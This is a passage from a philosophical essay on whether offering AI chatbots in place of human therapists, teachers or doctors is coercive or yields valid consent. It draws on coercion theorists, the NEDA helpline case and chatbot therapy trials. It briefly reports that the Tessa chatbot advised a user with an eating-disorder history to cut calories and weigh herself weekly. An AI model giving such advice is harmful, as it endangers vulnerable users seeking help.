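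A chatbot company that never owed anyone a therapist is like the private pharmacist. The insurer that requires eight weeks of app use is like the corrupt pharmacist, unless its contract already allows that condition. The patient who can reach his clinic only through automated triage is harder to classify. Kiener's *Coercion* contrasts an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says that employees must do their jobs or lose them. Only the first makes an illegitimate demand. If the patient is entitled to a doctor but not to any particular way of booking one, the clinic is setting terms as the second employer does. If the law or a contract entitles him to reach a human being, the clinic is making him give up data and accept risk to get something he should get without the system.

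Wertheimer's test therefore gives clear answers only to people who already agree on what the deployer owes. It also has trouble with coercion that seems justified. A police officer who tells an armed man to drop the gun or be shot has every right to say so, yet most people would say she is coercing him.

### The lecherous millionaire

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), imagined a poor woman whose child will die without expensive treatment. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she sleeps with him. His offer is not a threat by either baseline, because strangers do not normally pay for her child's care and, on the usual assumption, he does not owe her the money. From her point of view, however, he might as well be threatening to kill the child.

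Feinberg held that the millionaire's offer is coercive because it leaves the mother with "no choice" except to comply or suffer something unacceptable, even though the millionaire had nothing to do with the child's illness. Feinberg also accepted that the offer increases her freedom, because she now has a way to save the child. He judged coercion without using a baseline, by how much pressure the alternatives put on a person's will, given how bad that person thinks they are.

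If pressure is all that counts, the account treats too many offers as coercive. Feinberg measured the burden of a threat by adding the harm of complying to the harm of refusing. An order to fetch coffee or see one's child tortured is therefore extremely coercive, although fetching coffee takes almost no effort, and that is the right result for a threat. If the same sum applied to offers, a free chatbot would be coercive whenever the person opening it was desperate enough, almost regardless of what using it required of her. So would a surgeon's offer to remove a ruptured appendix. The millionaire's offer appals people largely because of what he asks for, and because it has nothing to do with the treatment.

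### Whether an extra option can reduce freedom

*Payment in challenge studies*, which concerns experiments that deliberately infect paid volunteers, applies Wertheimer's test to the payments. Money leaves participants better off in one respect, and they can still decline it. Defenders of offers can argue by the same reasoning that a chatbot does not reduce the freedom of the woman on the waiting list, since she can ignore it, but that a ban on it would.

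Garnett argues that someone can be coerced without losing any options. He imagines a prisoner so used to jail that she dreads leaving it. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her unless she escapes, and she does. She now has far more options, but the inmate has still coerced her. Garnett also imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. The man does so, not knowing that if he had refused, the robber would have collapsed from a heart attack before he could shoot. Since the man could have kept both his money and his life, the robber coerced him without removing any option.

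These examples show that counting a person's options is not enough to tell whether they were coerced. But both examples involve a threat, so they do not show that offers can coerce. Showing that requires an account of what the person making the offer does to the person who accepts it.

### Keeping a better option out of reach

One such account concerns how the recipient came to be so badly off. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) asked when a worker who must take a bad job or starve has been coerced, and sought an answer that did not depend on a prior theory of rights. He thought that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that explaining the wrong by broken obligations misses this.

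Zimmerman compares two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and the next day offers him a miserable job that will keep him from starving. The second owner had no part in the kidnapping but finds the man first and offers him an equally miserable job. Both proposals are genuine offers, because the man would rather work than starve. Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive. The second owner may exploit the man, but he did not make him dependent.

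An offer is coercive, on this account, if two conditions hold:

1. The recipient would strongly prefer some other starting position, and that position is feasible.
2. The person making the offer actively prevents the recipient from having it.

The starting position is the person's situation before any offer, such as being on the mainland with its better jobs. Whether a better position is feasible depends partly on what the proposer has done. If he merely fails to provide it, the cost of providing it can make it infeasible, but if he blocks it, his costs do not count. A slave owner therefore cannot argue that freeing his slaves is infeasible because it would ruin him.

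Zimmerman also compares two traders who charge an infected man an outrageous price for penicillin. The first has quietly bought up the whole supply, while the second happens to own the only stock left after an accident destroyed the rest. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the first coerces the man and the second only exploits him. By analogy, a company that bought every therapy practice in a town, closed them and sold the residents a chatbot would be coercing the residents, but a company that sold the same chatbot after the therapists had retired would not.

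Clinics that replace their own staff fall between these cases. A clinic that stops paying counsellors has arguably only stopped supplying something. If it also refuses to refer patients elsewhere, or holds the only public contract and leaves the posts empty, it starts to look like the kidnapper. Zimmerman faced the same difficulty with investors who deny capital to a workers' cooperative. He left open whether they were preventing it from starting or merely not helping, and said that in the latter case the wage offers would at most be exploitative.

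Motive may also affect whether an offer is coercive. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors. One brings a serious charge because he can prove it and only later thinks of offering a plea bargain. The other brings a charge he can't prove in order to frighten the defendant into a bargain. Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer, though he is unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention. A clinic that closed its telephone line to push patients onto a bot would resemble the second prosecutor, but a clinic that closed it because it had lost its funding would not.

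The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that this dispute may be partly about words. We could say that the kidnapper coerces the man by stranding him, then profits from this through the job offer. The same description fits a clinic that closes a line and then offers a bot. Patients have a complaint about the closure, and forbidding the bot would not resolve it.

### Serving someone else's purposes

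Members of the committees that review medical research often say that large payments to poor participants are coercive, while most philosophers say that payments cannot be, because they are offers. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, argue that the two sides are using different concepts. One is consent-undermining coercion, for which they adopt the rights-based test that Wertheimer developed. The other they call coercion as subjection, which is bad for the person but leaves her consent valid. It has three conditions:

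1. She does something because it is her only way to avoid an outcome she considers unacceptably bad.
2. Someone else got her to do it by helping to make it her only way out.
3. That person's reasons for wanting her to do it are not all reasons that also move her.

Millum and Garnett's main example is a drug trial that offers $100 to people who live on less than a dollar a day. The researchers violate nobody's rights, so the participants' consent is valid. But a participant who joins only to feed his children has to serve a scientific purpose he doesn't share. Offering him less would not help, because how trapped he is depends on how bad it would be to refuse. Millum and Garnett conclude that researchers who go ahead should pay more, to make up for the harm.

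In another of their examples, HIV patients who cannot get treatment elsewhere receive it through a study of immune disorders. Taking part subjects them to the researchers' purposes, but the study is still clearly permissible because it probably saves their lives.

The condition about reasons applies to AI services. Garnett describes someone in terrible pain who accepts a painkiller from a person who only wants to relieve the pain. Both want the same thing, so the sufferer is not serving a foreign purpose. If the pill is a new drug and the giver also wants to test it, the sufferer is subject to that further aim. A chatbot that a charity provides solely to get people through the night is like the ordinary painkiller, while one whose maker also wants the conversations as training data is like the new drug. The maker could similarly remedy this by collecting less data or making the service good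 enough to outweigh the imposition.

On Garnett's view, coercion can be a wrong done to someone or a bad thing in her life, and either can occur without the other. In his example of the wrong occurring alone, a corrupt customs official threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless he pays $100. The traveller could easily refuse, so he is never in the official's power, but the official still wrongs him. A desperate person who sells a kidney to a stranger may suffer the bad of coercion even though the stranger doesn't wrong her by coercing her.

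*Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (Millum and Garnett, 2020) replies to several critics of this division. Benjamin Rossi and William Smith doubted that any concept of coercion leaves out wrongdoing, because a person who complains of coercion is complaining that somebody wronged her. Millum and Garnett accept that their proposal revises ordinary usage, which they think confuses two things. Scott Anderson wanted to reserve the word "coercion" for cases where someone deliberately removes another person's acceptable alternatives, which would bring it closer to Zimmerman's kidnapper case. Danielle Wenner objected that letting researchers proceed if they pay enough allows the rich to dominate the poor. Millum and Garnett sympathise, but answer that refusing to run such studies would deny poor people the benefits.

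Kiener (2019) raises the objection that matters most for consent. *Consent, Threats, and Offers* describes Roger, a researcher who tells Peter that he will report Peter's drug crimes unless Peter joins his trial. Roger has every right to report a crime, so he threatens no violation of Peter's rights, yet Peter's consent seems worthless. In a second version, the police are already investigating Peter, and Roger offers to destroy crucial evidence if Peter enrols. This is a genuine offer, since Roger would otherwise do nothing, but Kiener thinks Peter's consent is no better.

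Millum and Garnett reply that blackmail is a general problem for rights-based accounts and may turn out not to undermine consent. They do not discuss the second version, which may also be a poor guide to offers in general because Roger proposes to commit a crime. Kiener's diagnosis is still useful. Roger uses a power he happens to have over Peter to get something unconnected with the proper use of that power, as the millionaire did. The same criticism would apply to an app that offered help in a crisis only to users who let it sell their disclosures to advertisers, but not to an app that kept a record so that it could remember what a user had said the day before.

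### The helpline and Tessa

The best-known case of an organisation replacing human help with a bot is that of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. For more than 20 years, a few paid staff and many volunteers answered its helpline for people with eating disorders and their families. NPR reported in May 2023 that, shortly after the staff voted to form a union that spring, NEDA told them it would close the line. NEDA cited the growing number of callers in crisis and the resulting legal liability. Its leaders told staff about a transition to Tessa, a chatbot that university researchers had developed to help prevent eating disorders, but in public the charity denied that Tessa was a replacement.

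Days before NEDA's helpline was due to close, Sharon Maxwell, an activist with a history of an eating disorder, reported that the chatbot Tessa had advised her to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weigh herself weekly. NEDA took Tessa down but still closed the helpline.

It is difficult to call the offer of Tessa coercive, whatever else was wrong with it. Callers could not have saved the helpline by using the bot, so NEDA was not using the closure as a threat. On Wertheimer's test, much depends on whether a charity that has answered the telephone for two decades owes its callers anything more than fair notice. NEDA had no contract with them and no legal duty to treat them. On Zimmerman's account, NEDA did remove a feasible option that callers would strongly have preferred. But it only stopped providing its own help and did not prevent anyone from calling other organisations. Its stated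 reasons were about its own burdens, and nothing in the reporting suggests that it closed the line to gain users for Tessa.

A caller who feared for her life and knew of no other help could still have been subject to NEDA's purposes, but only to the extent that they differed from her own. The clearer complaint is that NEDA closed the helpline and offered an unsafe product. The bot was also an extra option only briefly, since callers had neither it nor the helpline within days of the announced closing date.

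A start-up that offers the same bot to people it has never served is easier to judge, because it did not close an existing service. If it later begins to charge $20 a month, the new price would be a threat under a strictly historical baseline, because users normally paid nothing. Zimmerman rejects that result. If people can get a similar service elsewhere, the new price is merely unattractive.

### Which AI offers are coercive

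The accounts differ in how they treat three kinds of deployer.

| Account | Start-up offers a chatbot to someone it never served | Provider closes a human line, then offers a bot | Clinic or insurer makes care it owes conditional on using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Offer | Offer, if the line stays closed whatever callers do | Threat |
| Feinberg | Coercive if refusing would be unbearable | Coercive if refusing would be unbearable | Coercive if going without care would be unbearable |
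| Zimmerman | Not coercive | Coercive if the provider also blocks other human help | Coercive if it bars a feasible human route |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive | Not coercive unless it uses a duty as leverage | Coercive if the patient has no reasonable way round it |
| Millum and Garnett | Valid consent, but possible subjection | Valid consent, but possible subjection | Consent invalid on the rights-based test |

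The last column contains the strongest candidates. They don't depend on a disputed theory of offers, because the deployer is using something it already owes as leverage. A school would belong there too if it told parents that their child had to use its AI tutor to sit a mathematics exam he was already entitled to sit. Someone who gives in to such a demand has not validly consented, though the deployer might have another justification for requiring the system, such as a law that permits it.

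Most consumer chatbots belong in the first column. The companies do not owe their users a therapist, doctor or teacher, and did not put one out of reach. Only Feinberg's account would make these offers coercive, and only for users who could not bear to go without the chatbot. Even subjection requires that a particular chatbot be someone's only way out. Garnett notes that a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer. The same is roughly true of someone who can choose among several free chatbots, unless the companies all ask for the same thing and she would rather not give it.

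In the remaining cases, the pressure comes from someone other than the deployer, as when a government underfunds clinics and an unconnected company offers the bot. None of these accounts implies that the company coerces its users merely because someone else has wronged them.

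## Does it matter who made the human alternative poor?

Someone may consent because a third party, not the person receiving the consent, has coerced them. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, compares two payments. In the first, a thug tells a man to hand over money or take a beating, and the man pays. His consent is invalid, so the thug has no right to keep the money. In the second, the thug threatens to beat the man, who hires a bodyguard. The bodyguard is entitled to his fee, although the man would have kept this money too if the thug had left him alone. If threats make consent invalid, it is puzzling that the contract with the bodyguard is valid.

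A company that supplies a chatbot to the woman on the waiting list seems to be in the bodyguard's position. The health service owes her treatment and has not provided it, and the company offers some relief. If the comparison holds, her complaint against the service is no reason to doubt that her agreement with the company is valid. The service also could not use that agreement in its own defence. Enoch points out that if the man sued the thug for the bodyguard's fee, the thug could not defend himself by saying that the man had agreed to pay it.

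Whether the comparison holds depends on why the bodyguard may keep his fee, and philosophers have given several answers.

### The threat or the person who benefits

Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, argues that a third party's threat invalidates consent if it is illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision, regardless of who benefits. Valid consent requires the person with the authority to decide to make the decision herself, and under such a threat somebody else has in effect made it for her. A legitimate threat, however, may control a decision without invalidating consent. In one of his cases, a blind man with severe depression is terrified of electroconvulsive therapy, but his family will stop caring for him at home unless he has it. If they are within their rights to stop, his consent may be valid.

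This view would be bad for victims if nobody could ever act on invalid consent. In another of Millum's cases, a thug will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo at a particular parlour. The tattooist cannot stop him, and she asks for the tattoo because the beating would be worse. Millum thinks her consent is invalid but that the tattooist may go ahead, because this would be a reasonable joint decision, in which each person takes the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own.

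A joint decision can also take account of what the recipient can afford. Suppose the thug demands $100, and the woman offers her bicycle to a man who needs one to get to work. She would rather he gave her the money, but then he could not buy a bicycle. Millum concludes that he may buy hers. Similarly, a software company might be able to offer a chatbot, but not a therapist, at a fair price, and the woman on the waiting list could reasonably settle for the chatbot.

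Kiener (2022), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, objects that Millum's joint decision has all the essential features of valid consent. The woman asks for the tattoo, and the tattooist neither controls her choice nor wrongs her by going ahead. Kiener instead distinguishes consent that the recipient *obtained by* coercion, which is invalid, from consent that coercion *merely motivated*, which is valid.

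A recipient can obtain consent by coercion without threatening anybody. Suppose a thug threatens a woman to make her get a tattoo. If the tattooist charges her five times the usual price because he knows she is desperate, he exploits the threat, which invalidates her consent to the price but not to the tattoo. Now suppose the thug is a fan of the tattooist's work and would back down after one phone call from him. If the tattooist refuses to call, he helps the threat succeed, and her consent to the tattoo is invalid.

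Both cases have counterparts among AI services. If a company charged people on waiting lists five times its normal price, they could validly agree to use the chatbot without validly agreeing to the price. If it knew that a free counselling service nearby had places, but hid this to keep its users, it would resemble the tattooist who refuses to call. Kiener also thinks that consent can be invalid even when the recipient does not know what is wrong with it. He imagines a surgeon who fails to notice that an uncle is forcing a woman to donate a kidney. The surgeon could have spoken to her alone and issued a confidential statement that she was unsuitable. Her consent is invalid because he should have noticed. A doctor who recommends an app without checking whether the patient qualifies for an urgent appointment may fail her in a similar way. An app company does not have a doctor's relationship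 with her, so it has less reason to check.

Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, puts the test in terms of options. A coerced person's consent to someone else is valid if two conditions hold:

1. Her options include all those the recipient has a duty to offer her.
2. They include no option that reduces her autonomy and that the recipient has a duty not to offer.

The bodyguard passes if he has no duty to protect the man for free, but the thug would fail because he owes the man the option of keeping both his money and his health.

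Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that Gerver's test can treat too much consent as valid. Suppose someone will kill a woman unless she agrees to something terrible with another person, who promises not to act on her agreement. The other person has offered her every option he should, so the test seems to make her consent valid, but only as long as he never relies on it. Gerver denies that such consent is valid, but Bajaj and Tomlin find no basis for this in her account. The problem arises when saying yes is enough to avoid the harm, as when a patient must tick a box to get past a screen. It matters less when a person can get help only by using the service.

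### Penalties for saying no

The strength of the pressure on someone does not by itself determine whether their consent is valid. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, imagines a customer who wants to enter the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one version, he says that unless the owner lets him in, he will stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. In the other, he says he will spread false rumours, which would cost it the same amount. The owner gives in under equal pressure both times, but her consent is invalid only when he threatens to spread the rumours.

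Dougherty explains the difference with his Complaint Principle. Consent is invalid, unless something restores it, if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing and she has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty changes her incentives. The penalty may come from a third party. Under the Authorization Principle, her consent can be restored if she sincerely authorises the recipient to act on her behalf in circumstances he cannot control. In Dougherty's example, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She asks the bystander to do it, and her consent is valid because he does what she would make him do if she controlled his actions.

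A person's request is not sincere in this sense if she makes it only because asking will save her from harm. Suppose an insurer withholds therapy from patients until they register with an unconnected company's app, and never checks whether they use it. If a patient who registers only to get therapy could control the company, she would have it record her registration and collect nothing else. On Dougherty's view, a company that knows this does not have her permission to store her conversations.

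The woman on the waiting list faces no penalty for declining the chatbot, since she will wait six months either way. The Complaint Principle would apply if her service removed people from the queue for declining it.

Bajaj and Tomlin object that Dougherty makes consent under third-party coercion depend on a wish that ordinary consent does not require. A host who answers "If you must" when a visitor asks to come in has validly consented, however unwelcome the visitor is. They propose that consent under severe coercion is at most *partially valid*, meaning that it weakens but does not remove the recipient's duty to leave the consenter alone. The recipient may go ahead only if he has a further compelling reason, such as preventing serious harm, and even then he wrongs her to some extent and should regret it.

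On this view, someone who relies on partially valid consent has to show that going ahead helps. Full consent needs no such justification, since adults may agree to things that do them no good. If a health service had only partially valid consent to give the woman a chatbot, it could not answer doubts about the chatbot by pointing to her agreement. It would need evidence that the chatbot made her wait easier or safer. But the view is hard to extend to every third party. If a client's fear of a thug made his consent to hiring a bodyguard only partially valid, the bodyguard would wrong him by taking a fair fee, which seems absurd. Bajaj and Tomlin could reply that the thug wants to hurt the client and does not care whether he hires anyone, so the thug has not coerced him into hiring the bodyguard.

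### One thing rather than another

Enoch thinks all these disputes leave out part of what people agree to. On his view, consent is contrastive, meaning that a person always consents to something *rather than* to some alternative. Preferences work the same way. Someone with a toothache wants to go to the dentist rather than stay in pain, but does not want to go to the dentist rather than never have had the toothache.

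On this view, the same act can include valid consent to one comparison and no consent to another. The man agrees to pay the thug rather than be beaten, and he may be proud of keeping a cool head, but he never agrees to pay rather than keep his money and stay unharmed. To find out which comparison matters, Enoch asks which options the man was already entitled to, and against whom. The man has a right against the thug to keep his money and be safe, so the thug cannot rely on his agreement. But he has no right against the bodyguard that the thug should leave him alone. Between the man and the bodyguard, the threat is a circumstance like a coming storm, so the bodyguard needs only the man's agreement to pay for protection rather than go without it.

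Applied to the woman on the waiting list, the account has four steps:

1. *Complete the description of what she agreed to.* She accepts a chatbot rather than six months without help. In the invented figures used earlier, she chooses 5 over 3.
2. *Check that she validly agreed to that.* She needs capacity and information. A suggestion that Enoch reports in a footnote is useful here, namely that someone arguably cannot choose one option over another without knowing the relevant facts about the other. She would therefore need to know how the chatbot may fail and how long the wait is likely to be.
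3. *Ask what this deployer owed her before she agreed.* If it owed her only honesty, safety and care with her data, the comparison with the wait is the one that matters. If it owed her a therapist next week, which she values at 10, the relevant comparison is with the therapist.
4. *See whether she agreed to that comparison.* She agreed to a chatbot rather than the wait, but nobody asked her to accept a chatbot rather than a therapist.

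So the health service cannot treat her acceptance as a release from its duty to provide timely care. If it records her as treated because she has logged in, it is relying on an agreement she never made. The service would also have to offer a therapist to the man on the same list and let him decline, even though he values his last kind of therapist at only 4 and would probably have agreed to a chatbot instead. Enoch does not claim that consent is just the expression of a preference, and a guess about what a patient would choose does not waive what the service owes him.

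It is less clear whether the service also wrongs the woman by supplying the chatbot. Suppose a hospital must operate on a patient within three months but does so after nine. She signs the consent form on the day. She never agreed to the delay, but the surgeon does not assault her by operating. Enoch allows the relevant comparison to vary with the question, which seems right here. Whether the surgeon may operate depends on whether she wants the operation that day rather than none, while whether the hospital kept its duty depends on whether she agreed to the delay. Similarly, the woman can permit her health service to run the chatbot and read her messages without excusing the queue.

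Enoch's account also separates a threat's effect on a person's options from its effect on what she wants. The man would always have preferred paying a bodyguard to being beaten, and the thug only made that preference matter. Likewise, the woman probably preferred some help to none before the queue existed. The student's case may be different, because the shortage seems to have helped form the student's preference for not seeing a GP, which had come to feel like a waste of the doctor's time. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says it is natural to think that outside pressure on preferences weakens consent when the pressure is strong, comes from other people and arises from injustice, but that it is hard to explain why all three should be necessary.

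### From threats to shortages

Philosophers developed these accounts to deal with threats, and a long queue usually involves no threat. Kiener limits his account to severe and illegitimate threats. Dougherty explicitly leaves open whether structural constraints can invalidate consent. He does suggest asking which parts of her social environment a person must accept when she consents and which she can still complain about. Applying any of these accounts to a shortage of therapists is therefore an inference, and some of these inferences are safer than others.

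It is fairly safe to conclude that the woman's consent to an innocent company is valid. If a deliberate threat does not invalidate the bodyguard's contract, a shortage that nobody aimed at her gives even less reason to doubt her agreement. It is less safe to conclude that her consent to the health service fails in some respect, because the thug makes his threat to get the money, while a service with too few therapists usually wants nothing from the patients it keeps waiting. That second conclusion is more secure on Gerver's and Enoch's accounts, which depend on what the recipient owes, because a service can owe somebody treatment without threatening her.

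Enoch's discussion of sweatshops partly supports the view that it matters who made the alternative poor. Some workers validly consent to terrible conditions over unemployment, but they have never consented to those conditions over a somewhat fairer world economy. Whether a shopper may rely on their consent depends partly on whether the workers have a right against that shopper to a better system. The more the shopper cooperates with the system that mistreats them, the less their consent excuses buying what they make. Likewise, it is not enough for an AI company to show that it did not create the queue for human help, because it also matters whether the company helps keep that queue long.

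### Three deployers

The opening section described three suppliers, each providing a chatbot to the same woman. Suppose that in each case she has the capacity to decide and knows what she is agreeing to.

| Deployer | What it owes her | Gerver's test | Enoch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with no previous relationship | Honesty, reasonable safety, care with her data | Passes if she can refuse and leave freely | She agreed to the comparison that matters, so her consent counts |
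| Health service with a legal duty to treat her and a long queue | Timely treatment | Does not pass while it leaves out treatment it has a duty to offer | Her consent does not excuse the missing treatment |
| Health service that also dismissed its counsellors | Timely treatment | Does not pass, for the same reason | Her consent does not excuse the missing treatment, and the service cannot treat the shortage as somebody else's doing |

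Gerver's test gives sufficient conditions for valid consent, so consent that fails it may still be valid. The health service in the second row cannot use the test to justify relying on the woman's agreement, but it may have another justification. On Bajaj and Tomlin's view, it would have one if the chatbot clearly helped her, although it would still wrong her to some extent.

The health service in the third row is both thug and bodyguard, because it created the danger and now offers the protection. It therefore cannot use the bodyguard's defence that someone else created the danger. If it dismissed the counsellors in order to move patients to the chatbot, its conduct also resembles what Kiener (2026), writing about economic duress, describes as manipulating supply until the other side feels it has no viable alternative.

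A deployer that had no duty to provide the human service is harder to criticise on these grounds. If the charity that closed its eating disorders helpline owed callers no more than fair notice, then someone who later accepted its chatbot could have given valid consent under both tests.

Many real companies sell to the health service rather than to the patient. A contractor that fills a gap the service could not fill is working with a body that is failing in its duty, but has no part in that failure. A contractor that sold its product as a way for the service to dismiss its counsellors has helped to cause the shortage. Enoch would say that this contractor is in cahoots with the service, and that the patient's right to a better option therefore holds against the contractor as well. He accepts that some cases fall in between, such as a bodyguard who makes little effort to stop the thug because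 threats are good for business. A company that lobbies against funding for therapists, or whose contract rewards it for every patient who never sees one, would be closer to the thug than a company that refers patients back to the clinic.

The patient agrees to use the automated triage system because he would otherwise go without a doctor, so his use of it does not show that he has given up any right he has to reach a human being. The parents of the pupil with no mathematics teacher may sign a form for the AI tutor, but they are choosing it over no lessons. If the school owes the child a teacher, it still has to look for one. A ministry that set teachers' pay so low that nobody applied cannot defend itself by citing the parents' signatures, which it never asked for.

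### When every background is unjust

Enoch warns against a theory that would make nearly all actual consent invalid. Almost all consent is given in societies that are not perfectly just. If every injustice that contributed to an agreement invalidated it, a badly paid cleaner could not validly rent a flat or consent to treatment for an illness she caught in damp housing.

The bodyguard comparison avoids this for the AI company. The woman's agreement is valid unless the company owed her something better or helped to deprive her of it. The cleaner's agreement with her landlord is valid for the same reason. But this solution relies on the idea of working together with a wrongdoer, and if that idea is read too broadly, the original problem returns. The therapist who sees the woman after six months works for the service that kept her waiting. If that counted as working together with a wrongdoer,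 the woman could not validly consent to the therapy. One could avoid this absurd result by asking what the individual recipient of consent could have done, as Kiener's account does. On that account, a recipient's failure to offer a way out invalidates consent only if the way out was available without an unreasonable burden. The therapist could not have seen her sooner without making another patient wait.

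A more general doubt about the contrastive view is that, like Nozick's account of voluntariness and Wertheimer's test for coercion, it gives clear verdicts only to people who already agree on what is owed. Enoch grants that he is not the first to consider what people are entitled to, and claims novelty only for the structure his account gives to that idea. The structure is still useful, because it lets a critic object to the health service without telling the woman that she did not know what she wanted.

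### A duty the budget cannot cover

The verdict on the health service assumes that it has a duty to treat the woman in time. Suppose its budget pays for 1,000 courses of therapy a year and 1,500 people need one. It treats the most urgent cases first and wastes nothing. If it saw her next week, someone sicker would wait longer.

Kiener holds that failing to provide an alternative does not invalidate consent if providing it would place an unreasonable burden on the recipient of the consent or on others. Here the burden would fall on other patients. He imagines a tattooist who could rescue a woman with a smaller and less painful tattoo, but only by suffering severe injury himself. If she agrees to the larger one, her consent is valid. The service also passes Gerver's test if nobody can have a duty to offer what they cannot provide. It may then owe the patient only a fair place in the queue.

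But inability can excuse a failure without cancelling the duty. A debtor with no money is not to blame for missing a payment, but he still owes it and must pay when he can. If the duty to treat her works like a debt, the service should treat her once it has the money, even if the chatbot has made her wait easier. The law may also set a deadline that makes no exception for a shortage of funds. In either case, the service may not drop her from the queue because she uses the chatbot. She accepted the chatbot rather than wait without help, and giving up her place would need a separate agreement.

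A limited budget also justifies withholding only the care that the service could not have afforded. Suppose a chatbot for all 1,500 people costs as much as 50 courses of therapy, so the service treats 950 people instead of 1,000. Of the 550 who go without therapy, 500 do so because of a lack of money and 50 because the service bought the chatbot. Buying it may be a good decision if it does enough for everyone else, but the service has to defend the purchase on those grounds and cannot say that human help for those 50 was unaffordable.

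The clinic's manager cannot raise its budget, and so may be in much the same position as the innocent tattooist, with the government, which set the budget, as the third party. The government cannot say its own spending decision was beyond its control, but it can still argue that the alternatives cost too much. Kiener does not say how much cost is unreasonable, and notes that philosophers disagree about how much someone must bear, with answers ranging from anything short of a comparable sacrifice to no real cost. A minister who could fund the missing therapists with a small tax rise has a poor excuse on most of those answers, but a minister who would have to close a cancer ward to fund them has a good one.

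## Is the AI service better than nothing, and is nothing the right comparison?

A health service that buys a chatbot with money that could have paid for therapy has to show that the chatbot does enough good. So far that has only been assumed, with invented figures of 5 for six months with the chatbot and 3 for six months without help. Randomised trials can test the assumption by assigning people by chance to the AI service or a comparator (whatever the other group gets instead) and measuring the difference afterwards. A trial against a waiting list estimates the gap between 5 and 3, but estimating the gap between 5 and the 10 given to a good therapist requires a trial that includes therapists.

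Researchers usually state the difference in standard deviations, which lets them compare trials that used different questionnaires. An effect of 0.2 means the average user of the service ends up better off than about 58 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 79 per cent for an effect of 0.8.

### Therapy trials and what they compared

The best-known trial is of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, which Heinz and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reviews it in detail. Two papers by an Israeli team, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, appear to describe one trial of a chatbot called Kai, though *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports 995 students and *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based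 mental health* (2026) reports 977. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compares a therapy app, ChatMind, with ordinary ChatGPT. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a year-long trial of a maternal health chatbot.

| Chatbot and length | Participants | Comparator | Excluded | Completion | Change in depression score (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) |
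|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 4 weeks | 210 American adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | Waiting list | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | 7 people withdrew | Fell 6.1, against 2.6 |
| Kai, 12 weeks | 977 distressed Israeli students | Group therapy; waiting list | People with severe psychiatric disorders or already in psychotherapy | 64% answered three months later | Fell 0.9, against a fall of 0.3 in group therapy and a rise of 1.0 on the waiting list |
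| ChatMind and ChatGPT, 3 weeks | 147 English-speaking adults recruited online | Each other; no intervention | People in psychiatric treatment | 39% finished every ChatMind session, 62% every ChatGPT session | Both about 0.45 standard deviations better than no intervention |
| Maternal health chatbot, 12 months | 400 pregnant people and new parents from American minority groups | Monthly children's books | People who did not speak English | – | No significant difference |

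A drop of five points or more on the PHQ-9 is considered clinically meaningful, and Therabot's users improved by more than that. But people on the waiting list improved by 2.6 points without the chatbot, so it accounts for about 3.5 points of the users' improvement. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and about 27 per cent of them were also receiving other treatment.

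Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can make the treatment look more effective than it is. Furukawa and colleagues found in a 2014 analysis of psychotherapy trials that people on waiting lists did worse than people who got no treatment at all, perhaps because they put off helping themselves until their turn came. This matters less for the woman with a six-month wait, because she really is on a waiting list. But her wait is far longer than the trial's, and nobody has shown that a benefit measured after four or eight weeks lasts for six months.

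If it does, the Therabot result would support the claim that she is better off with this chatbot than in the queue. It would not show that the conversation caused the benefit, because Therabot's users also got daily prompts and expected to be helped. A cheaper tool might do as much. Kuta and colleagues found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on any measure, though their trial was too small to detect a modest one.

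The meaning of "nothing" has also changed since these trials began. Kuta and colleagues told their comparison group not to use any chatbot for psychological help, but real patients are free to use one, as many British users did after losing the Ash app. So for a clinic thinking of buying a specialised product, the realistic comparison for many patients is the free chatbot already on their phones.

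Pooled effects are smaller than Therabot's. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues) combined 39 trials published up to October 2025 and found effects of 0.31 on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. Only eight of those trials used generative AI. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a later analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots, which found an effect of 0.21 on depression and no statistically significant effect on anxiety. A stricter calculation made the depression result uncertain too. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed anyone for more than three months. Both averages mix comparators, so they are hard to apply to any one person. For example, an effect of 0.21 might combine a large gain over waiting with no gain over a self-help book.

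In the maternal trial, chatbot users scored 0.23 points lower on depression after a year than people who had received children's books, and the trial ruled out a benefit much larger than one point. However, participants did not have to be distressed to join, so many had little room to improve, and the average could hide a larger benefit for those who were distressed.

### Trials with human therapists

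The Kai trial is the most useful for the better-than-nothing argument because its participants wanted psychological support and had no access to formal services. It also included a human service, weekly group therapy in person. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell by 0.9 points among users of Kai, the AI, and rose by 1.2 points both in group therapy and on the waiting list. Most of the AI's advantage of about two points over group therapy therefore came from anxiety rising in the therapy groups. The trial ran in Israel from April to October 2025, a period that included a war with Iran, so a rise in anxiety is unsurprising.

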